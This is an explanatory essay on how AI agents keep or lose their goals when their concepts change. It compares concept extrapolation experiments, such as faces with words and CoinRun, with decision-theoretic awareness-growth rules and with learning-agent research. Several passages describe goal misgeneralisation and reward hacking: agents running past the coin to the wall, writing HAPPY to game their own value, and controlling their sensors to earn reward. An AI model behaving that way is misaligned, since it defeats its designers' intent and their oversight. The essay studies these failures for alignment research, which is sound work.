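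Once an algorithm has both classifiers, a person can choose between them by labelling a single mismatched picture. That label also determines how to classify every other mismatched picture, so it is much more informative than an ordinary label.

Lee, Yao and Finn had already published a method that can do this, "diversify and disambiguate". It trains one network with several outputs, or heads. Every head must classify the labelled pictures correctly. On the unlabelled pictures, the method penalises mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's predictions reveal about another's. Someone then picks the head that does what they want.

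In Aligned AI's comparison, this method worked best at a mix rate of around 50 per cent, probably because it rewards pairs of classifiers with no mutual information. If half the pictures are mismatched, and both words and both expressions are equally common, knowing the word doesn't help predict the expression. A classifier that reads the word and one that recognises the expression then have no mutual information. If only 10 per cent are mismatched, the two correct classifiers agree nine times out of ten and share about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The method penalises them for this and may select a worse pair that disagrees more often. Aligned AI tuned a version of its own method for low mix rates, because an AI in use would ideally notice an ambiguity the first time it arose.

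A commenter thought the benchmark had more to do with clustering than with unfamiliar situations. One could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, use the labels to identify the two familiar groups, and assign the other two in both possible ways. He added that an AI prepared for every possible split would need many more than two classifiers. Aligned AI replied that the benchmark was a toy version of a tool that would monitor systems in use and help engineers when a feature splintered unexpectedly. His point about the number of classifiers still seems right, since ten features that always agree in training give ten simple candidates before counting combinations.

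### The coin and the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained agent can fail in a new environment. It may lose its skills, for instance because a change of contrast makes the screen hard to read. Or it may keep its skills but use them for the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralisation. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over lava and monsters to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learns to go right. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent still skilfully avoids the monsters but runs past the coin to the wall.

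In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) on this game. They trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. For comparison, they used a simple program that runs and jumps to the right at random.

The ACE agent also began with the ordinary levels, where it recorded which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no rewards. It moved mostly to the right and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each level. The algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

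One version of the agent, "prudent ACE", maximised the average of the two candidates. For the other version, a person chose the coin after seeing two pictures, one typical of each candidate. This agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
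| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

The random program's score shows how often an agent gets the coin just by passing through. The standard agent beats that score by less than 4 percentage points, and its skill at getting past monsters and lava could explain the difference. The ACE agent with a human answer beats the random program by 16 points. In one level, the standard agent misses the coin and jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent turns back to get it.

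This is decent evidence that a system can find an ambiguity in its goal without being given new rewards. The comparison favours ACE somewhat, because the ACE agent practised on levels with moved coins and the standard agent did not. Armstrong and colleagues also give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on those levels, so it is hard to know how good 71.70 per cent is. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm arrives at its candidates, so other researchers can't check whether it would find the right ones in a less tidy game.

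Varying the coin's position during training also works in CoinRun, and is much simpler. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a website with videos of trained agents, shows an agent that trained with the coin at random places in the last fifth of the level and learned to go for the coin wherever it was. Designers who know that their training data doesn't distinguish two goals can usually separate them like this, but ACE would be useful when they don't know.

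Armstrong and colleagues hope the agent will eventually choose the right candidate without human help. But the two candidates fit its rewards equally well, so it would need other information, such as general knowledge of what people want from games with coins.

These experiments are several years old, and each was built around one known ambiguity. They don't show how often today's much larger systems misgeneralise their goals, or whether the same methods would detect these failures.

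### Is splintering just distribution shift?

Machine-learning researchers already use the term "distribution shift" for when a system meets data unlike its training data. One commenter asked how splintering differed from several other familiar ideas, such as underspecification, in which many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. The faces and the coins are both examples of underspecification, so it is fair to ask what the new term adds.

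Another commenter argued the point further with the example of a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs. It learns to go by colour, so it fails when shown a white cat, but its features are the same as before and it has not refined its model. The commenter concluded that splintering, unlike distribution shift, is something a system does to itself by changing its model.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for either problem might work for both. The commenter answered that the two problems call for different preventive measures. Engineers can guard against distribution shift by controlling the system's surroundings or having it detect unfamiliar data, and against splintering by restricting how the system revises its model. Armstrong said he was mostly interested in what an agent could do for itself once it suspected trouble, without anyone switching it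 off.

The distinction seems worth keeping for an agent whose concepts change, because a monitor that detects only unfamiliar data would miss a diamond maximizer that lost track of its goal by finding a better way to represent carbon.

The same commenter proposed preventing splintering by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, and keeping both in every later model. This would give the reward a stable meaning, but the agent could then earn it by controlling what its sensors pick up, as AIXI does with its webcam.

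He also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous case. Armstrong replied that he saw detection as a matter of degree and as one part of a process for handling such situations automatically.

A different objection, that splintering will solve itself, may well hold for an AI's beliefs but need not hold for its goals. A commenter on the CoinRun results argues that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can do science, and that any such AI can recognise two hypotheses that fit the same evidence and find an experiment to separate them. It would notice that "get the coin" and "go right" had always coincided, and it would test them or ask. But an AI that already wants to go right can work out that its designers meant the coin and still have no reason to fetch it.

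## Do the two approaches agree on the same case?

Aligned AI's example of pictures of faces with words on them suits both concept extrapolation and the awareness-growth rules equally well. Suppose an agent makes pictures of people and has learned to value "happy" ones. It was trained only on pictures in which the face and the word matched, so its old model has just two concepts, "happy" and "sad". It gives each a credence of 0.5 and values happy pictures at 10 and sad ones at −10, so the tautology has a value of 0.

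The new model describes the face and the word separately, which makes four kinds of picture. Both approaches keep the old values for pictures where the face and word match. Neither determines the value of a picture where they don't match, but concept extrapolation gives the agent a way to find out that value.

### Mismatched pictures with credence zero

If the new model takes its probabilities from the training pictures, its credences are these:

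| | HAPPY | SAD |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.5 | 0 |
| No smile | 0 | 0.5 |

This is a refinement, and the old credences carry over unchanged. The mismatched pictures are null propositions, so the rules don't constrain the agent's attitudes to them. The ratio rule covers only propositions with some credence, and Jeffrey's theory gives null propositions no desirability. Even if we gave a smiling picture marked SAD some value x, it would make no difference:

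V⁺(smile) = (0.5 × 10 + 0 × x) / 0.5 = 10.

By the same calculation, the desirability of "the word is HAPPY" is also 10. Nothing in the agent's attitudes distinguishes caring about smiles from caring about words.

The agent can still behave badly. On AXRP, Armstrong described a version of the example in which the AI becomes able to change the text on its pictures, as a toy model of wireheading. Suppose our agent has to choose a word for its next picture before it sees the face. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is as good as the news that the agent has performed it. This agent is certain that word and face match, so the news that the picture says HAPPY is also news that the person is smiling. It will write HAPPY every time, even if its designers succeeded in making it care about smiles. If it understood that writing a word doesn't change a face, it would have to give some credence to mismatched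 pictures.

It can't correct the mistake by conditionalisation either, because conditionalising never raises a credence from zero. Mahtani notes in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* that this blocks one defence of the ratio rule, in which a new possibility starts with zero credence and gains some credence in a second step.

### Mismatched pictures with some credence

Now suppose the agent gives a credence of 0.1 to each mismatched kind. We can treat this as an expansion whose old domain is the matched pictures. The ratio rule gives the two matched kinds 0.4 each. Conservative desirability extension keeps matched happy pictures 20 points above matched sad ones, and leaves the mismatched pictures free. All three of these agents obey both rules:

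| Picture | P⁺ | Value follows the face | Value follows the word | Mismatches are best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, HAPPY | 0.4 | 10 | 10 | −2.5 |
| No smile, SAD | 0.4 | −10 | −10 | −22.5 |
| Smile, SAD | 0.1 | 10 | −10 | 50 |
| No smile, HAPPY | 0.1 | −10 | 10 | 50 |

Suppose each agent can give up one point to change SAD to HAPPY on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. The first agent gains nothing from the change, so it leaves the picture alone. The second gains 20 points and the third gains 72.5, so both make the change. The isotope case left the same kind of choice open, but here the two most natural choices conflict.

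*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption about acts that further restricts the new probabilities. A similar assumption for pictures would make the face independent of the word and give each of the four kinds a credence of 0.25. This would settle the credences, though independence would be a strange conclusion to draw from training pictures in which the face and word always matched. The assumption would not restrict the values any further.

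The agent could instead treat the discovery as a refinement in which the mismatched pictures have some credence. It must then decide which old concept each of them falls under. If "happy" maps to "smile", smiling pictures must still average 10. The agent whose value follows the word fails this test, because its smiling pictures average (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10)) / 0.5 = 6. If "happy" maps to "the word is HAPPY", the agent whose value follows the face fails in the same way. The result therefore depends on the embedding, and whoever chose the embedding had already chosen between face and word.

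Even the right embedding doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. An agent that maps "happy" to "smile" could value smiling pictures at 15 with HAPPY written on them and −10 with SAD, and unsmiling pictures at 10 with HAPPY and −15 with SAD. Smiling pictures average 10 and unsmiling ones −10, as the rule requires, but the agent would still give something up to write HAPPY on a picture of someone who isn't smiling.

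### What concept extrapolation adds

Concept extrapolation should produce one candidate reward for the face and one for the word. Armstrong's naturalness condition would probably exclude a special bonus for mismatched pictures. The two candidates score a smiling picture marked SAD differently, so the agent can detect the conflict and ask somebody which candidate is right.

None of the three agents in the table has any reason to ask its designers what they wanted. Each already has a definite attitude to every kind of picture, and the awareness-growth rules don't require it to treat that attitude as a guess. An agent could use more unlabelled pictures to improve its estimate of how common mismatches are, but it couldn't learn from them whether its designers wanted smiles.

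Suppose instead that an agent thinks the face and the word are equally likely to be what its designers meant, and it has to make one of the two mismatched pictures. If it doesn't ask, either picture has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. If it asks first, it can make the one worth 10, so it should be willing to give up to 10 points for the answer. If it is choosing between two matched pictures, the answer is worth nothing and it doesn't need to ask.

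This calculation works only if the agent cares about what its designers meant. An agent that already values words for their own sake could learn that its designers meant the face and still write HAPPY.

### A side-by-side comparison

| | Awareness-growth rules | Concept extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes as input | Old credences and desirabilities, the new propositions and an embedding | A reward or labelled examples, and new features or situations |
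| What it holds fixed | Ratios between old credences, and old desirabilities given the old domain | The reward in the situations where it was defined |
| What it leaves open | The embedding, and most attitudes to new propositions | What counts as a simple candidate, and which candidate is right |
| When it asks for outside information | Never, unless someone adds a rule for doing so | When the candidates disagree about something that matters |
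| What counts as failure | An old ratio or comparison changes | The agent misses an ambiguity or settles on the wrong candidate |

An agent can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If the designers wanted smiles, an agent that values the word has failed at concept extrapolation, although it obeys both awareness-growth rules. Another agent might correctly choose the face but raise its credence that the next person will smile from 0.5 to 0.75, merely because it now has separate concepts for face and word. That would break the ratio rule, and the agent might start turning down opportunities to make people smile.

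### Where the rules do better

If an agent starts writing HAPPY on everything, its designers need to know whether it values the word itself or values smiles and falsely believes that the word guarantees a smile. If it has the false belief, they should correct its beliefs about pictures, and a new reward would not help. The awareness-growth rules make this distinction easier because they treat credence and desirability separately. Armstrong's models also contain probabilities, but his definition of splintering is about the reward.

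The rules also preserve differences in desirability exactly, which matters for an agent whose concepts change many times. If two successive changes each satisfy conservative desirability extension, so does their combination, provided the second embedding starts where the first one ends. The second change can shift every desirability in its old domain, but it shifts them all by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Happy pictures will still be 20 points better than sad ones after ten such changes. If each change could instead reduce the gap by 5 per cent, ten of them could reduce it to 20 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 12.

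Designers could also use the rules to test a proposed extrapolation. Suppose the agent's old model already distinguished broad grins, which it valued at 14, from slight smiles, which it valued at 6. The two were equally common, so the average value of a happy picture was 10. An algorithm that had seen only the labels "happy" and "sad" might propose a reward of 10 for every picture marked HAPPY. This fits all the labels but erases the 8-point difference between grins and slight smiles. Conservative desirability extension rules out this proposal without anyone looking at a mismatched picture.

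That is some evidence that the agent cared about faces, but a more elaborate reward for words would also pass the test. That reward could give −10 to everything marked SAD and use the width of the smile only to rank the pictures marked HAPPY.

The test can also reject a good extrapolation. When the furnace agent acquired the concept of carbon monoxide, its designers wanted the value of diamond to fall. If Steele and Stefánsson are right that there is no general notion of conservative change, designers can't always say which old comparisons ought to survive. A candidate that fails the test therefore deserves a closer look, but shouldn't always be rejected.

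### Using the rules as constraints

Each approach supplies something the other lacks, so combining them makes sense. The rules would exclude unacceptable extensions of the old values, and concept extrapolation would provide a way to choose among the rest.

Before the agent's model changes, the designers would record its credences and desirabilities for the propositions they care about. When the model gains new concepts, the designers would choose an embedding, as in Roussos's two-stage theory, and use the ratio rule to check the new credences. Concept extrapolation would then produce candidate values, and the designers would check each one against the old comparisons. Finally, the agent would look for choices on which the candidates that pass disagree. It would ask about the choices that matter and act cautiously until it had an answer.

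For the pictures, the designers should choose the expansion map, which sends "happy" to "smiling and marked HAPPY". Either refinement map would settle the choice between face and word before the algorithm had produced any candidates. But expansion isn't always safer; with the diamond maximizer, it lost the information that everything except diamond was equally worthless. The designers could run the procedure under several embeddings and treat any difference in the results as another question for a person to answer.

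With the grins included, the procedure would reject the crude reward for words and keep the reward for faces and the elaborate reward for words. A person could choose between these two by saying whether an unsmiling picture marked HAPPY is any good. So the constraints would remove one candidate but would not reduce the number of questions the person has to answer. They would be more useful where the old model made many fine comparisons, because a candidate based on the wrong feature would be more likely to change one of those comparisons.

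The combination still depends on the algorithm finding a good candidate. The designers may have wanted the people themselves to be happy and valued the pictures only as evidence that they were. If the algorithm's only candidates are the face and the word, a person will presumably choose the face. The agent will then obey both rules and follow its instructions, but nothing in its values will count against asking miserable people to smile.

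### Has anyone linked the two literatures?

No published work seems to apply reverse Bayesianism or conservative desirability extension to model splintering. Researchers in the two fields have had some contact, though. Mahtani thanks an audience at a workshop on decision theory and the future of AI for comments on her paper.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) cites the papers on reverse Bayesianism and describes a learning agent that discovers new states. The agent needs a starting value for each new state, but "value" here means an estimate of future reward. The paper deals with predicting reward in unfamiliar states, whereas Armstrong deals with a reward that has itself become ambiguous.

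The closest link is *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post about AI systems that commit to a plan and later think of something that would have changed it. Its main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. One driver, Alice, knows the other can predict what she will do, so she commits herself to keep going and expects him to swerve. When he keeps going too, it occurs to her for the first time that he may be crazy and never swerve.

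The post recommends that Alice work out what credence she should have given to crazy drivers from the start, and then follow the plan that would have been best given that credence. If the credence is high enough, she should swerve. According to an appendix, using the ratio rule to set such credences seems plausible at first, but the objections of Mahtani and of Steele and Stefánsson show that the rule can't be a general norm. The post is almost entirely about beliefs and plans. It leaves for future work whether agents should be equally open-minded about their values, with a footnote that mentions ontological crises.

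One of the post's results also matters for values. A sane driver who can predict Alice may keep going on purpose to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. The post describes this risk as an acceptable consequence of planning well. A commenter objected that agents would then compete to influence what the others become aware of.

An agent that revised its values whenever it met an ambiguous picture would face a similar risk, because anyone who could show it pictures could choose when those revisions happened. Conservative desirability extension would prevent such a person from changing the agent's ranking of matched pictures, but the agent's attitude to mismatched pictures would depend on who answered its question.

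## Have learning agents been built that gain concepts and keep their goals?

Computer scientists have built several agents that gain concepts while they learn to act. The most developed ones carry over their old probability estimates almost as the ratio rule requires. They also end up pursuing the right goal, but only because they keep receiving rewards and can ask a teacher what the rewards depend on. None of the agents has to work out what an old goal means in new terms.

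### Searching for unknown actions

Much of the research on learning to act uses Markov decision processes, or MDPs. At each step of an MDP, the world is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The state and the action determine how likely each possible next state is, and the agent receives a reward. The agent may have to learn these probabilities and rewards, but it usually knows from the start which actions it can take.

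*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops this last assumption. Its agent knows only some of the actions available in each state, but it has a special "explore" action that may reveal another. Exploring might mean trying out the controls of a video game or thinking about a chess position. The agent realises that it may be missing something, so its unawareness is fairly mild.

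What the agent can learn depends on the discovery probability D(j, t), which is the chance that its t-th attempt to explore reveals a new action if j actions are left to find and all earlier attempts failed. For someone looking for the power button on a phone, the chance rises with each failure because there are fewer places left to look. For a mathematician looking for a proof, it probably falls because each failure suggests there may be no proof.

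The agent can learn to act almost optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite, and no attempt is certain to succeed, there are problems that no algorithm can learn to solve well. Suppose that one action is missing and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The chance that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

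which is always more than a half. However long the agent explores, it will probably never find the action, even if it knows exactly how much reward the action would bring.

When the sum does grow without limit, an algorithm called URMAX works. It assigns the maximum reward to anything the agent hasn't tried often enough, which gives the agent a reason to try everything. The agent also explores each state a fixed number of times before concluding there is nothing left to find. Suppose each attempt to discover an action has a 1 per cent chance of success, there are at most 100 states, and the designers accept a 5 per cent risk of overall failure. The discovery probabilities for each state must add up to at least ln(4 × 100 / 0.05), or about 9, so the agent explores each state 899 times. The chance of missing an action in any one state is then less than 1 in 8,000.

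URMAX starts without the reward function and learns the reward for a newly discovered action by taking it. Exploring therefore changes what the agent can do without raising any question about what its goals should be. The same is true of the later *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, 2020), which treats a robot as unaware of which few of its enormous number of possible movements are worth making.

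### A teacher who names new variables

Some concepts are very hard to find by trial and error. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) imagine an agent that grows barley and has learned which seeds and fertiliser to use. One year the crop is deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent would probably never have learned the concept of a fungus by planting more barley.

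Innes and Lascarides develop the idea in two 2019 papers. *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* covers one-off decisions, such as which drug to prescribe, and *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* covers sequences of decisions. In both, the agent describes the world with a set of variables, such as whether it is raining, and learns which variables influence which others. It starts out unaware of most of the variables and actions, and it can't observe a variable or perform an action it hasn't heard of yet.

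The teacher mostly leaves the agent alone, but if it has been doing badly for long enough, she tells it that a different action would have been better in the last step. This action may be new to the agent. She doesn't describe the situation in full, because that might introduce dozens of unfamiliar variables at once. The agent provisionally assumes her advice applies to every situation that looks the same to it.

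An agent can discover that it lacks a concept when its teacher's advice appears to contradict itself. Suppose the teacher recommends an umbrella over a sun hat on Monday and a sun hat over an umbrella on Tuesday. An agent with no concept of rain sees no difference between the two days, so the advice seems contradictory. It asks what was different, and the teacher tells it about rain. The awareness-growth rules don't cover this discovery, because they apply only once an agent has gained a concept.

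With this teacher's help, the agent's expected loss compared with the best policy eventually falls to a level the teacher tolerates, whatever concepts the agent started with. But the proof assumes that the teacher knows the whole problem, never makes a mistake and speaks a formal language, and that the agent can observe a variable as soon as she names it. The agent's vocabulary only grows, and each old variable keeps its meaning, so nobody has to choose an embedding for the variables themselves. The method would not help an agent that replaced the concept of atoms with that of fields.

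### How close is the carry-over to the ratio rule?

When the agent hears of a new variable, it can't observe the variable's value in past trials. It could estimate the missing values, but that takes a lot of computation. Innes and Lascarides instead have it discard its old data and keep the probabilities it inferred from them. They describe the growth of the agent's hypotheses as a sort of reverse Bayesianism, citing Karni and Vierø, but don't derive their method from the axioms.

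The agent first updates its hypotheses about what influences what. Suppose it has a credence of 0.7 that recovery depends only on whether the patient takes a drug, and 0.3 that age matters too. Then it learns of a gene. In Innes and Lascarides's sequential version, the agent moves a tenth of its credence in each old hypothesis to a variant that includes the gene.

| Recovery depends on | Before | After |
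|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Drug and age | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Drug and gene | – | 0.07 |
| Drug, age and gene | – | 0.03 |

The credences of the old hypotheses stay in the ratio 7:3, as the ratio rule requires. The method also sets the credence of the new hypotheses, which the ratio rule does not specify.

It also avoids Mahtani's problem of counterparts. The old hypothesis "drug only" could correspond to "drug, and not the gene" or to "drug, with or without the gene". The new ratio is 0.63 to 0.27 on the first reading and 0.70 to 0.30 on the second. These are equal because the same fraction of each old hypothesis's credence goes to its own variant. In the shower example, the two readings gave different ratios because all of the new possibility's credence went to one side of the ratio.

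The one-off version keeps the ratios only approximately, because the agent gives 99 per cent weight to its carried-over credences and 1 per cent to its original prior, which favours simple hypotheses. The 1 per cent is there because what the agent learned with its old concepts might have been wrong.

The agent must also carry over its estimates of how likely each outcome is, and this step matches the ratio rule less closely. Suppose it has seen 1,000 patients, of whom 500 took the drug, and 400 of those 500 recovered. When it hears of the gene, it replaces this data with the equivalent of five imaginary patients. Half of them, or 2.5 patients, took the drug, with 2 recoveries and 0.5 failures. The estimated recovery rate is still 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. If the gene might matter, the agent divides these counts equally between people with and without it, so the estimated rate is 0.8 for both groups.

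But the agent is now much less sure of the 0.8. Before the discovery, it thought that the next two patients on the drug were about 16 times as likely both to recover as both to fail, since 0.8² / 0.2² = 16. Afterwards, a single recovery or failure would change its estimate a lot. Even if it assumes that the gene is irrelevant, the ratio is

(0.8 × 3/3.5) / (0.2 × 1.5/3.5) = 8.

Neither of these propositions mentions the gene, so the ratio rule would have kept the ratio at 16. The designers could keep the ratio closer to 16 by using 1,000 imaginary patients instead of five. But the agent would then be very confident that the gene made no difference, and would need far more evidence to learn otherwise.

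### What the experiments found

The clearest figures come from the 2018 paper, in which Innes and colleagues randomly generated ten decision problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables, seven of them actions. The standard agent started with one action and one outcome and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mix of trials and messages from the teacher. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The table shows how much less reward per decision, on average, each agent's final policy earned than the best policy. The two columns are for the problems on which the standard agent did best and worst.

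| Agent | Loss, best problem | Loss, worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Standard: gains variables and keeps its estimates | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Gains variables but resets its estimates each time | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Never adds a variable | 1.85 | 3.05 |

Keeping the old estimates reduced the loss by more than half on one problem and by about a third on the other. Some of this improvement may have come from asking more questions, since the agent that kept its estimates learned 19 variables on average and the agent that reset them learned 17. On the problem where keeping the estimates helped most, the two agents earned almost the same total reward over the whole run (70,043 and 70,079), so the benefit was in the final policy.

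The 2019 experiments were larger, and Innes and Lascarides report them as curves of reward over time. One used a one-off problem with 36 variables and 5,000 trials. Another used a simulated factory with 774,144 combinations of state and action, where the agent's initial model included only one task, connecting two parts. In both, the agent that kept its estimates reached a near-optimal policy sooner than the one that reset them.

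These results show that keeping old estimates is better than discarding them. They are weak evidence for the ratio rule itself, because Innes and Lascarides didn't test an agent that carried its estimates over in a way that broke the ratios. The 2018 agent also treated outcomes more crudely than its successors did. When a hypothesis included the new variable, the agent started from even odds and ignored the old recovery rate.

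A smaller test shows how much the agent's concepts depend on the teacher. A robot has to fetch coffee for its owner, and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. It starts out knowing only how to move and whether its owner has coffee. A strict teacher eventually tells it that it can pick up an umbrella, but a tolerant one never does, because getting wet matters little and she considers the robot's policy good enough.

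### Where the values come from

The agents in these experiments also have to learn which variables their reward depends on. Suppose an agent making diamonds has never heard of isotopes. Two diamonds that look identical to it earn rewards of 10 and 4. No reward function over the variables it knows can fit both results, so it asks the teacher what else the reward depends on. The teacher tells it about isotopes, and it learns the reward for each isotope by making more diamonds. It doesn't need the averaging formula or a list of candidate rewards.

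In the barley example, the agent might ask what it cares about besides yield and protein, and learn that it cares about bad publicity. This would be an odd question for a person, but it makes sense for the agent because the true reward function exists outside the agent and the teacher knows what it contains.

When Innes and Lascarides's agent discovers a new variable, it keeps its estimate of each state's value unchanged, so it treats the variable as making no difference until it has evidence about it. The same policy of indifference was dangerous in the carbon monoxide case, where nothing would have corrected it. Here it is only a starting guess, and later rewards will correct it if it is wrong.

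"Value" here means expected future reward, as it does in the 2025 paper on unknown unknowns. An agent can lose all its estimates of this value and still recover. The factory agent that reset its estimates after every discovery still learned to behave well, only more slowly. A diamond maximizer that lost its utility function, however, would have nothing to relearn it from.

Because it relies on rewards, the agent may also notice an ambiguity late. If it had learned from the matched pictures of faces and words, it would have had no reason to ask a question. It would notice the problem only when a mismatched picture earned an unexpected reward, which would require someone to keep supplying correct rewards after training. The ACE agent in CoinRun had to find its ambiguity without such rewards.

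## What if the concepts are learned and nobody supplies the map between them?

Innes and Lascarides's agent learns each new concept from a teacher who names it, and its old variables keep their meanings. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which form their own concepts during training. A network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn each input into lists of other numbers, called activations. The awareness-growth rules take the old propositions, the new ones and the embedding between them as given, but a trained network doesn't supply any of these.

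### Why the rules need a map

Suppose the furnace agent is a network. It used to value a gem at 30, dust at 10 and graphite at 0, with credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After more training, it distinguishes three results. Engineers don't know what these results are, so they label them a, b and c. The network values a at 0, b at 30 and c at 10.

If a is graphite, b is a gem and c is dust, the agent's values have survived. If a is a gem and b is graphite, the agent now wants graphite and thinks gems are worthless. There are six ways to pair the new results with the old ones. As long as the engineers are free to choose the pairing, conservative desirability extension is compatible with any reshuffling of the old values. If they had the right pairing, they could check the old values by subtraction. Finding the embedding is therefore most of the difficulty of applying the rules to a trained network.

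The evidence for the map has to come from something other than the agent's attitudes. If the new credences in a, b and c are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, only one pairing preserves the old ratios, and that pairing makes b a gem. But engineers who choose a map because it satisfies the ratio rule can't then use the rule to test whether the agent's beliefs have changed. Matching by value would be worse. If they pair each new result with the old one whose value is closest, they will conclude that the agent's values survived even when it has come to prefer graphite.

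### Matching two models by their predictions

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt to compute a map between an agent's old model and its new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. Whenever the agent acts, the model moves to a state determined partly by chance, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The designers have assigned a utility to every state of the old model. The two models share only the agent's possible actions and sensor readings.

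The map, φ, runs from the new model to the old one. For each new state s, it gives a probability φ(t|s) to every old state t. The utility of s is then an average of the old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t|s) U₀(t), summed over all the old states t.

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map, from the old model to the new one, and looks for the pair of maps that comes closest to making the models interchangeable. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give an answer close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should be true in the other direction, and a state and its translation should lead to similar sensor readings. A program adds up the discrepancies for all actions and adjusts both maps to reduce the total.

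In his example, a robot believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The second column below shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which the old locations are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

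| New location | Old counterpart | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The robot still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The values in the last column also look sensible, although nobody told the program that the new middle location was between the old second and third locations.

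The procedure settles some questions that conservative desirability extension leaves open. If carbon-12 diamond and carbon-13 diamond look and behave alike, φ should map both to "diamond", which would give them the same value. Every new value is an average of old ones, so the agent can't value fullerenes at 1,000 when the best old result was worth 30, but it also can't rate a workshop full of carbon monoxide below the worst result it already knew about.

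Averaging also shrinks differences in value between old states. Suppose the robot's goal was to stand at the third of its four locations, so that location was worth 1 and the second was worth 0. If the robot adopts the five-location model and later returns to the old one, using de Blanc's maps each way, the third location is worth 0.856 and the second 0.134, a difference of about 0.72. A conservative rule with an exact embedding would have kept the difference at 1.

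A more basic limitation is that the map depends only on what the models predict, while a goal may depend on something else. For example, a furnace might make diamond or graphite with equal probability and seal the result in a box that can never be opened. The agent's model has a state for each sealed box, but the two states look the same and respond identically to every action. A map that swapped them would fit the predictions equally well, so the program could give the box of graphite the value of the box of diamond.

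De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has over a million states, so a map between two such models contains more than a trillion probabilities. His program also reached different solutions from different random starting points, and it couldn't improve them by small adjustments. In a larger problem, the agent's new goal might depend on where the search began. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when the models are continuous. The designers must also understand the old model well enough to assign its utilities, and he notes that they may not if the agent learned the model from experience.

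### Concepts that a new model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an old concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in a new model, whatever that model is. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants to know when her latent Λ must be a function of Bob's.

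Suppose a stone splits in two, and X₁ and X₂ are detailed descriptions of the halves. Alice's latent is the material, diamond or graphite. Either half is enough to identify the material, which makes it redundant:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If the halves have nothing else in common, the material also mediates between them. Once Alice knows that the stone is diamond, the exact arrangement of atoms in one half tells her nothing more about the other:

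P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent, M, also mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it fully explains whatever the two halves have in common. They prove that if Λ is natural, then Λ = g(M) for some function g. Each half reveals the material, so the material is part of what the halves have in common, and M must contain it.

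They also prove that a mediating latent has this guarantee only if it is natural. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ to be a function of Bob's. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and the redundancy condition requires it to be a function of each.

In the isotope case, each diamond was all carbon-12 or all carbon-13. "Diamond" doesn't mediate, because if Alice finds carbon-13 in one half, she can infer that the other half is carbon-13 too. The natural latent is the material together with its isotope. But "diamond" still has a counterpart in any new model that explains what the halves share, because the proof requires only that the old concept be redundant and that the new one mediate. This helps designers, whose concepts will usually be coarser than the best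 available ones.

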